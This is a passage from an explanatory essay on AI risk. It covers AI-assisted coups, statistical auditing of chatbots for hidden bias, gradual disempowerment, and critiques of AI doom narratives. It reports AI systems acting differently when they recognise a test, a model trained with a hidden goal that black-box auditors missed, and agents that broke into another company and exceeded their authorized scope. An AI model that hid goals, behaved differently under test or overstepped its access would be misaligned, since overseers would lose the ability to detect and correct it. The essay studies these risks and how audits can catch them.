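Better control of AI doesn't remove the danger, because these systems would be doing what the plotters wanted. Unlike in a machine takeover, the AI needs no wish for power of its own. The plotters would also run a serious risk, because they would have to give their AI enough power to defeat the state, and they might lose that power to it if its real goals differed from theirs.

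Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and avoid giving any small group sole control of the most capable systems. But Policy Gradients notes that the only American agencies in a position to monitor models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has great leverage over the AI companies. A president who wanted AI loyal to him would therefore be in charge of the agencies checking for it.

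### Would rivals or journalists expose it?

Competition between AI companies offers some protection. A voter who distrusts one chatbot can ask another, and two campaigns with equally good chatbots may cancel each other out. But campaigns often have to rent their models from the same few companies. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a company could then give one side an advantage by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access.

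Rival chatbots can also make the same mistakes, because they draw on the same web pages. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Google's AI Overview, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated an unfounded allegation against a Senate candidate. The allegation showed signs of a Russian disinformation campaign. Ordinary candidates influence chatbots, too. Marketplace reports that a candidate for a Denver transit board found that chatbots didn't recognize his race as real, so he set up profiles for himself and his opponents on the election site Ballotpedia.

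The false allegation also shows what independent media can do. AFP's fact-checkers debunked it, and the chatbots cited professional fact-checkers when AFP tested them again. Journalists have a harder job when the influence occurs in private conversations, because a misleading answer, unlike a television ad, may appear on only one person's phone.

### Testing for invisible control

If someone claims that an AI already secretly controls everyone and that the lack of evidence shows how clever it is, no observation could prove them wrong, which is a good reason to dismiss the claim in that form. More specific claims, such as that a certain chatbot favors one party's candidates, can be tested.

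An auditor could ask the chatbot to compare two candidates, then swap their party labels and ask again. If an unbiased chatbot would prefer each candidate about half the time, she would need roughly 10,000 conversations with each labeling to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points. A computer can run that many cheaply, so a bias large enough to move a national election would be hard to hide from anyone who looked for it.

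A rare trigger is harder to find by testing. If it affects one conversation in a million, 20,000 tests have only a 2% chance of hitting it. But a trigger that rare couldn't swing an election either, since it would probably not appear even once in the 400,000 conversations in the example above. The more people a hidden influence reaches, the easier it is to detect. It is most dangerous where a few conversations matter a great deal, for example in a ministry or a military headquarters.

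This reasoning assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with the public, but some models have behaved differently when they appeared to recognize a test. Even when a model isn't changing its behavior for a test, people can dispute whether the test matched public use. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that a research group asked Claude questions about how to vote and got wrong or outdated information on about a third of them. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the group ran part of its tests through the interface for programmers. The group said it had compared that interface with the public website and found similar results.

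Auditors do much better at finding a model's hidden goals when they can examine its inner workings and training data. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. All three teams with this access succeeded. The fourth team failed. Like journalists, voters and most governments, it could only talk to the model.

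## Could people lose control without any AI seizing it?

A society could gradually lose control of its future even if no AI system had hidden goals. This scenario is called gradual disempowerment. The argument that it could happen is fairly strong, but there is little evidence that it is happening anywhere, partly because few people have tried to measure it.

### Getting what you measure

The best-known early version of this fear is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. His scenario starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that someone can measure quickly. He thought the more usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system takes its creators by surprise, was probably wrong.

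A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. A police force can likewise count reported crimes more easily than actual crimes, and an investor can measure her wealth on paper more easily than her control over anything. Institutions already drift towards whatever is easy to measure. Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between how well people pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't, because it can search through far more ways of improving a number.

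A police force might ask an AI system to reduce complaints, for example. At first the system does this by preventing crime. Later, the easiest way to reduce complaints further is to hide the force's failures and discourage people from complaining. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the arrangement becomes too complicated for them to correct without AI, and the AI they use to correct it is also pursuing a measurable goal. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a time.

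He calls this "going out with a whimper", and it could happen without any AI system seeking power. The essay's other half describes a "bang", a takeover scenario in which some systems have learned to seek influence and stop cooperating during a war or a disaster, when people can no longer recover.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Christiano said people couldn't simply take the work back once they had delegated it to the equivalent of 100 billion employees. They would have nobody else to do it, and the system could stop them if they tried.

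### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the idea its name and its fullest defense. They argue that states, markets and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they couldn't run without them. People influence institutions visibly by voting and shopping, and less visibly because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and ideas need people to repeat them. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

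Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for work about 60%. A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because someone pays her for her own work. If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want. A company that required human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make employers more dependent on AI.

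On this account, governments built schools and widened the vote partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Soldiers could also refuse orders, and people who study AI-assisted coups worry about losing that check. Kulveit and colleagues add that it could disappear even if nobody planned a coup, because each army would automate to keep up with the others.

The argument about culture is more speculative. In the past, an ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without healthy believers. The nearest thing to an example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some of those models slip into the persona after a few lines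 of prompting. But people posted the conversations because they found Sydney entertaining, and companies now usually train their models not to imitate it, so people still controlled this piece of culture.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable but lose their influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who produce more elaborate art and share it more widely than before, but have little say in the states around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get necessities because AI systems can use land and energy more profitably and outbid them.

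### A state that no longer needs wages

Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and all other income, mostly company profits, at 20%. AI quadruples the size of its economy, while the share that goes to wages falls from 60% to 10%. The figures are invented, apart from the 60% starting share.

| Stage | Output | Wages | Tax from wages | Tax from profits | Wages' share of tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
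| Early | 100 | 60 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Middle | 200 | 80 | 24 | 24 | 50% |
| Late | 400 | 40 | 12 | 72 | 14% |

The middle stage looks successful because wages have risen by a third and the government collects almost twice as much tax. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages also rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so people could be very happy with the economy when it reaches the turning point.

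In the late stage, wages have halved but the government collects 84, so it can pay people a total of 40 and restore their income to its middle-stage level. Nobody needs to go hungry, and the politicians who arranged the payments may be proud of them.

People have less bargaining power in the late stage, though. A general strike would then threaten only a seventh of the government's revenue, down from most of it in the early stage. A school used to pay for itself by producing taxpayers, but now a power station for a data center brings in more revenue. Redistribution solves the economic problem by making everyone rely on the state's money, just as the state comes to rely less on theirs and has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

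They support this with the example of *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Political scientists disagree about how strong the effect is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not, on the whole, make them more authoritarian. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. So a country with good institutions may be able to keep them after its government gains another source of income. But even the richest oil state still needs human police and officials, so we can't learn from its history what a government would do if it needed neither.

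Loss of control in one part of society can also spread to others. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so weaken the laws and attitudes that protect human workers. Some remedies for one part would worsen the problem in another. A state that protected people from manipulative AI-made media would gain power over what they read, and giving voters more direct control of the state would also give more control to whoever shaped their opinions.

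### Collapse and guardianship

In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, society can keep working smoothly while people matter less and less. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, instead describes how society could collapse. She distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones, in which lesser harms weaken society until an ordinary shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

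Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and criminals break into household devices. Each problem seems manageable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash. People no longer trust any source of news, and they riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and they drift into wars.

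Civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers this objection by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so that a local outbreak of Covid-19 could disrupt economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, and connections also let undamaged regions help damaged ones. Her argument gives better reason to expect worse crises than to expect an irreversible one.

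Researchers who study surveillance or disinformation often treat extinction as somebody else's subject. If lesser harms can add up, they are partly working on the same problem as researchers who study extinction. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor separate sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks that build up across banks.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AGI that acts in people's best interests and makes better decisions than they do about work, money and love. Because people would make worse choices on their own, they stop choosing for themselves and gradually lose the ability to think critically or look after one another. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over the affairs of someone who can't manage them. The situation would be even worse than his comparison suggests, because a court can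 end a conservatorship but would be in no position to end people's dependence on the AGI.

Krook assumes that no benefit could compensate for losing autonomy, but many people would disagree if the benefit were a cure for their child's cancer. He also treats handing over decisions and losing skills as much the same as losing autonomy. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) distinguish more carefully between them in *Who's in Charge?*. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but no power over her life. In their view, losing a skill matters when a person needs it to see the world accurately, judge what she values, or act on those values.

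### Why the loss is hard to see

Gradual loss of control fits the idea of change that outruns understanding better than any other feared scenario. A takeover would be an identifiable event, but people could lose control gradually even if they had a good reason for each step and were right to take it.

A town's planning office might buy software to recommend decisions on building permits. In the first month, an officer checks nine out of ten recommendations. The software turns out to be good, applications pile up, and after a year she checks one in ten. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong and she catches every error in the ones she checks, the number of wrong decisions that get through rises from 2 to 18 per thousand, even though the software hasn't changed. Yet continuing to check nearly every recommendation would have wasted public money.

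*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines systems that can only give advice. Such a system gains influence as its user stops questioning what it says. A safety test before launch may therefore correctly show that no single answer can do much harm, but the result will go out of date as the user's habits change.

Nobody is responsible for tracking the combined effect of thousands of such offices. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority and no agreed objectives. Humanity has stayed resilient because its many parts tend to fail in different ways, but that would be less true if most of them relied on the same few AI models. Politicians also have a reason to focus on other problems. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative account of the world around 2049,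 governments rush to help industries that visibly collapse, while the slow decline of people's role in the economy never becomes urgent enough for them to address. In this scenario, elections still take place, and representatives approve what algorithms recommend.

One expert who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, suspects that people will lose track of what millions of AI agents are doing with one another. In that case, even a government that wanted to work out what the agents were doing overall might not be able to.

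### What the numbers show

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labor's share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. They would also track the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. They admit that nobody knows what levels of these measures would mean trouble.

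| What to measure | What data exist | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of income | About 60% in the US, roughly stable for a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues | Well-paid managers who approve whatever the software suggests |
| Decisions delegated to AI | Agents in under 10% of most business functions, by Stanford's count, but leading 26% of research and development at Anthropic, by its own | Decisions that a person signs without reading |
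| Ability to take decisions back | A few studies of lost skills | Institutions that never try |
| Conversations that could disempower users | Severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 Claude conversations, according to Sharma and colleagues | Effects that build up over years |

Labor's share of income shows no sign yet that society has stopped needing workers, but it is a crude indicator. A narrower official measure, which covers American businesses outside farming, began drifting down around 2000, long before companies had chatbots, so a further fall would not necessarily be due to AI.

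The ability to take decisions back matters most, because it determines whether a loss of control is temporary or permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. An organization could test this by switching its AI off for a day to see whether the staff could cope. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied something close to this in Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. When doctors there worked without the AI, they found growths in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before the clinics had it. The study was observational, so other changes could explain some of the drop, but it suggests that people can start to lose a skill within months, although these doctors could presumably regain it with practice.

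Sharma and colleagues carried out the largest study of individual users. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website for signs that Claude might distort users' picture of reality, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions that depended on their values. In one pattern, users asked for complete romantic messages, sent them almost word for word, and immediately returned for the next one. Some later regretted it, including one who wrote, "it wasn't me".

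The most common severe problem, a distorted picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But if ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users each had just one conversation a week, the same rate could mean hundreds of thousands of severe cases every week. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user does afterward.

Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This is weak evidence that the problem is growing, because it comes only from conversations that users chose to rate, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. It is more worrying that users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers train models partly on human approval, so they could make the problem worse by giving people what they like.

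None of this tests the claim about institutions directly. As a possible link, Sharma and colleagues suggest that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone, even when the joint work reflects the person's values less faithfully. A direct test would take similar agencies or companies that had delegated different amounts of work to AI and compare how quickly they responded to complaints from the public.

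### Ownership, votes and warnings

People might stop working and still be in charge because they would own the machines. Kulveit and colleagues respond with Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. That shows that owning older assets isn't enough to keep power in a fast-growing economy. But the entrepreneurs were people too, and someone with shares in AI companies would own the assets that were growing.

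Christiano's worry about owners is harder to answer. An investor might try to use her fortune for some purpose, but AI advisers skilled at keeping clients satisfied might only persuade her that she has succeeded. Ownership also protects only those who have it, and most people's main asset is their ability to work.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, responds to the fear of gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI. They could tax AI and give the money to those who lose their jobs. The paper adds that such a tax might do less economic damage than a tax on people, because an AI may not prefer leisure to work.

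All this is true today, and it is the best reason to think the problem can be solved. Voters could require governments to keep human officials in certain posts, or to give every citizen a stake in AI companies before wages fall. But the reply gets weaker with time, because it depends on governments needing people to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that ignored an election result now would face strikes, unpaid taxes and possibly a mutiny. Voters would therefore have to act while they still had that power, in something like the middle stage of the tax example, when wages were rising and the case for drastic measures looked weak.

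Well-behaved AI could help by warning people. An official could ask it whether her agency was becoming too dependent on AI, and get an honest answer. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests, and better forecasting tools. But a warning helps only someone who is able to act on it. A company director may understand that automation is bad for society and also know that her company will fail if it alone refuses to automate. AI might also make it easier to negotiate an agreement and check that everyone was keeping it. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

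### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in these scenarios hardly ever fight back. He concentrates on Kasirzadeh and on Kulveit and colleagues, and argues that the feedback loops they describe all make matters worse. In real history, he says, people who dislike what a technology is doing to them organize against it, and this changes how it develops.

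English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers did the same in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to poison training data, and the 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on AI. The workers now under threat are often highly skilled and may be better at organizing. He imagines societies splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or relationships depend on AI, and radicals who have lost their work or independence to it. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union and China regulate AI quite differently from the United States, and this counts against the claim that disempowerment would be global.

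The machine-breakers lost, which makes them an awkward precedent for successful resistance. Jedlička admits that the direct effect of such revolts was often brief. The gradual scenarios also include some resistance. Christiano expected populist movements, but thought that they would be badly aimed and that countries which slowed down would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and that automated police could stop protests before they became effective. Jedlička is right that these are brief answers to a large question. Both depend on the assumption that the side with the better technology wins, but skilled workers could gain a lot by walking out while companies still needed them.

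Jedlička also argues that people may react to a singularity before it arrives, or even if it never does. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who believed that a technological singularity was near might change their politics and investments so sharply that they transformed society without any superintelligence. He calls this a *social singularity*, meaning a break in how society behaves, caused by the expectation of a break in technology. People's reaction might even prevent the technological singularity they expected.

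His definition requires a reaction strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest alone doesn't meet it. The year 2026 offers some candidates but no clear case. Stripe's founders planned around a singularity they had dated to 1 January, but one company's plans are not a social upheaval. More than 1,100 AI researchers asked governments to prepare a way of slowing down, which is an anticipatory response, but a request alone doesn't redirect AI. Local opposition has stopped American data centers, but residents can object to noise and electricity bills without having any view on superintelligence. OpenAI paused some of its training in August after its agents had broken into another company, so it was reacting partly to something that had already happened.

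Jedlička concedes that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. The effect of the unrest would depend on when it came. In the middle stage of the tax example, a general strike would put half of the government's revenue at risk and stop much of the economy. In the late stage, the government could lose all the tax it collects from wages and still have nearly three times its original revenue.

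## Are these fears fiction, religion or marketing?

Critics often argue that people picked up their fears of AI from films, inherited them from religion, or heard them from companies with something to sell. There is good evidence for all three influences. But a belief can be true whatever its origin, so critics also have to find a fault in the arguments themselves. They have found that some versions are faulty because no evidence could disprove them.

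### The robot revolt

The word "robot" and the story of the robot revolt both come from *R.U.R.* (Rossum's Universal Robots), a play that the Czech writer Karel Čapek published in 1920. The word comes from *robota*, or forced labor, according to The Conversation. In the play, a factory makes robots from synthetic flesh, not metal, and sells them as workers, until they rise up all over the world at once and kill everyone except one man. The play appeared three years after the Russian Revolution, and its first audiences could easily have taken it as a story about workers and owners.

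Later writers gave the machines military roles. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), United Nations forces use them as weapons against the Soviet Union. In *The Terminator* (1984), a computer network that runs America's defenses decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. In the 1991 sequel, it starts the war because its operators try to switch it off, which is close to what Omohundro predicted in 2008.

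Fiction also has stories in which people lose control to machines without a fight. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and depend on a machine that nobody fully understands, and they die when it breaks down. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots that exist to protect people from harm gradually stop them from doing anything.

These stories reach a lot of people. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents hadn't seen any of the AI films listed, which included *The Terminator*. Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* argues that science fiction misleads even experts, and claims that Stephen Hawking wrote about robots wiping out humanity because of the film *Transcendence*. The claim about Hawking is a little unfair, because his 2014 article, written with Stuart Russell and two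 physicists, mentioned the film at the start and then warned readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction.

### What the British public feared

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of Cambridge University sorted the ideas in 300 works of fiction and nonfiction into four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hope of living forever, for example, goes with the fear of losing one's humanity in the process.

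In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then surveyed 1,078 members of the British public online about all eight ideas. Respondents rated each idea on two scales of 1 to 10, one from concerned to excited and the other from unlikely to likely. The table counts only ratings of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10.

| Idea | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
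| Immortality (hope) | Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Ease (hope) | Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | Replace the need for people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Gratification (hope) | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
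| Alienation (fear) | Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance (hope) | Provide smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising (fear) | Make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

Many people worried about an uprising, but more worried about obsolescence and alienation. The uprising should rank first if these fears came mainly from films. The comparison is rough, because the statement about an uprising didn't mention violence, and the statements about obsolescence and alienation overlapped. When 622 of the respondents described AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction and two named *The Terminator*. But 156 brought up robots, though most AI systems don't involve them, so films may have influenced how people picture AI more than what they worry about.

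The survey predates ChatGPT. In May 2026, researchers at King's College London also found more fear than excitement in Britain, according to Euronews (2026). Four in ten respondents thought AI had more disadvantages than advantages, and the researchers named jobs, especially for young people, as the main concern.

### Does a story's age count against it?

Writers choose plots that audiences enjoy. A machine revolt has the villains, battles and ending that a story about a planning office slowly ceasing to check its software would lack. Readers therefore have good reason not to assume that a vivid scenario is likely. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* makes this point about the thought experiments in popular books on AI, which are easy to talk about but may not show where the greatest risk lies.

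A scenario's appearance in fiction isn't a reason to think it false. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). Airmen drop them by hand, and they go on exploding for days. Wells got most of the details wrong, but the physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932 and worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the next year. Anyone who dismissed atomic weapons in 1940 because they came from a novel would have been wrong. But most inventions in old novels never appeared, so being in one isn't evidence for a scenario either.

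A better criticism is that some people who warn about AI use stories in place of evidence. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for relying on vague theory illustrated with parables, and says that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction. Mechanize is a startup that wants to automate work, so it has an obvious interest in the dispute. But it is right that a parable can only explain an argument, so the victory of Sable, the book's fictional AI, is not evidence that a real AI would win.

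### The religious reading

Some scholars of religion think predictions of a singularity more closely resemble the end of the world in the Bible. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarizes Geraci's argument that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil borrowed the structure of their predictions from Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. Both traditions divide the world in two, with mind and machine on one side and body and biology on the other. Believers feel trapped on the wrong side, because bodies die and brains learn slowly. They expect a glorious new world to replace this one, and they expect to enter it by leaving their bodies, in this case by uploading their minds. The timetables are also similar. In Revelation, Christ rules on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem, and in Moravec's and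 Kurzweil's version, technology creates a paradise on Earth before machine minds replace biological life.

The symposium, in the journal *Zygon*, followed a 2018 conference at the former home of the Panacea Society in Bedford, England. The society's last member, who still expected Christ to return, had died six years earlier. One contributor, Beth Singler, argues that anxiety underlies both hopes and fears about AI.

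Kurzweil has encouraged the comparison with religion. He calls the singularity humanity's "destiny", and when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." Fisher and Severini distinguish people like him, who treat the transformation as inevitable, from people like Nick Bostrom, who in 2009 called it likely if current trends continued and superintelligence proved feasible. The religious criticism is much stronger against Kurzweil, because calling an outcome destiny leaves no room for evidence that might change the prediction. The criticism hardly applies to gradual disempowerment, a scenario without a day of judgment, a chosen people or a paradise.

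People who predict the end of the world also have a terrible record. Just Tech, published by the Social Science Research Council, cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dated predictions of the apocalypse, mostly religious. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds modern predictions about nuclear war, pollution and overpopulation, though it says each prediction has to be judged on its own reasoning.

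A forum post called *Memetic Judo #1* replies that this record is a valid but weak argument, because few of the failed predictions had the support of many experts on the subject. The record is also biased, since nobody would be alive to add a correct prediction of extinction to it. And precautions may have prevented some of the predicted disasters. Even without these objections, a standard rule of thumb applied to 200 failures in a row gives the next prediction about a 1 in 200 chance of coming true, and most people would take precautions against extinction at those odds.

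The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres criticize the politics behind AGI as well as its religious side. In a 2024 paper they group seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL, including transhumanism, which aims to overcome human limits with technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. They trace the movements back to twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In Fisher and Severini's summary, Gebru and Torres argue that enthusiasm for AGI owes less to science than to an ideology friendly to authoritarianism and a new form of eugenics.

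This history may explain why some people find a future without biological humans attractive, and it is a good reason to ask who would benefit from such a future. It doesn't show whether that future is possible. Scientists of every political view still use the statistical idea of correlation, even though Francis Galton, who developed it, also coined the word "eugenics". Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what load it has to carry, but nobody can list everything that a system meant for every task has to do safely. People who fear an AI takeover could accept that argument without changing their minds about anything else.

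### The marketing charge

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, tells Gulf News that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and that AI companies find them tempting because they help with recruiting. He advises one of those companies himself, as a member of an OpenAI council on frontier risk. The arguments could help with recruiting because a young engineer may prefer a company that claims to be deciding the fate of humanity to one that sells advertising.

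Talk of a singularity can also make a product look more impressive than it is. In The Week, Gary Marcus describes how employers boast that AI has let them cut staff and then quietly hire people again. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, make a similar point about the Hugging Face attack, also in The Week. They say the attack was a gross security failure at OpenAI, but people who imagine a mind inside the software describe it as an awakening, which makes the company look powerful rather than careless.

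Regulation could be another motive. LaBossiere's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026) suggests that frightening talk could persuade governments to adopt rules that rich companies can afford to follow and new competitors can't. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* argues that the companies have the simpler aim of getting people to accept AI as inevitable and debate only how to build it. It notes that most people in the industry who give these warnings keep working there.

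These motives are plausible, but they can explain almost anything a company might do, whether an executive plays down the danger to protect sales or warns about it to advertise. The most helpful cases are those in which people had nothing to sell or gave something up.

Marketing may have spread the fear, but it can't have started it, because Good, Vinge and Omohundro wrote about it before anyone could sell a chatbot like today's. In a blog post in February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

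Some people have also given up jobs or risked money to speak out. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company and risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million, though it later let him keep them. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his equity had vested. According to a CNN transcript in Zuesse's *How could AI produce catastrophe, and what can prevent that?* (2026), Coxon wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private.

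People who voice these fears can be sincere and still be wrong, and Coxon's post did bring him worldwide attention. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that interviewers assume the people who build AI know best what it will do. Someone who trains models may know a lot about their abilities but very little about power grids, armies or viruses.

Pauses cost companies money, so they are harder to dismiss as marketing than interviews are. After its training pause in August, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported. But OpenAI had legal and commercial reasons to be careful, because its agents had just broken into another firm. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI found its agents hard to control, but weak evidence that it expected them to kill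 anyone.

Predictions of extinction also seem to work badly as advertising to the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more in response to messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. The companies could still be aiming such predictions at investors, recruits and legislators, who may react differently.

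### Could anything disprove them?

Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on safety at OpenAI before joining the AI Now Institute, has a different objection, which applies even to people with no motive to exaggerate. She argues in Vesti.bg that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof, or it becomes like a religious one. The article compares predictions of extinction with Elon Musk's plans to send people to Mars, which anyone can check by asking whether he has a ship that can get there and a lander.

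Many warnings about AI fail her test. "AI will one day kill everyone" can't be proved wrong because it sets no deadline. Adding a date and a probability helps less than it seems to. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 0.1%. If extinction happens, no one will be left to compare the forecasts. If it doesn't, the result will favor the second forecaster by a factor of only about 1.1, because the first gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%.

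A claim about the end of the world can be tested before the event. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* gives the example of physicists who wondered in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction would release energy faster than the air could lose it, and found that it wouldn't. They could do this because they knew the relevant physics fairly well. Nobody has equations that predict what goals a trained AI system will have, so neither side can settle the argument this way.

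People can, however, test the steps that lead to a takeover. The Hugging Face attack supported the claim that agents pursuing a harmless goal would seek access and allies, a claim that could have turned out false. Three teams with access to a model's training data and inner workings found a hidden goal in it, which is evidence against the claim that nobody can find such goals. Nobody can safely test the whole of the last step, in which AI defeats people trying to stop it. Khlaaf's objection is therefore strongest against people who are certain about that step.

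Skeptics should meet the same standard. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses Pinker, a psychologist, of finding it implausible, at each new generation of models since 2019, that AI could become any more intelligent. If that is fair, Pinker made a testable prediction and it failed. But Alexander's argument that AI will keep improving until it is more intelligent than people is only the first step in the case for catastrophe.

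### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Talk of extinction might help AI companies, whether or not they intend it, by drawing attention away from harms they are causing now, such as biased decisions and false information. The journal *Nature* took this view in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial as asking people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI as a threat to humanity makes people less concerned about its present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about the threat to humanity, five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The items were real headlines and opening lines that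 ChatGPT had rewritten in a single style, so that differences in the writing wouldn't affect the results. In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in the third they gave all three ratings.

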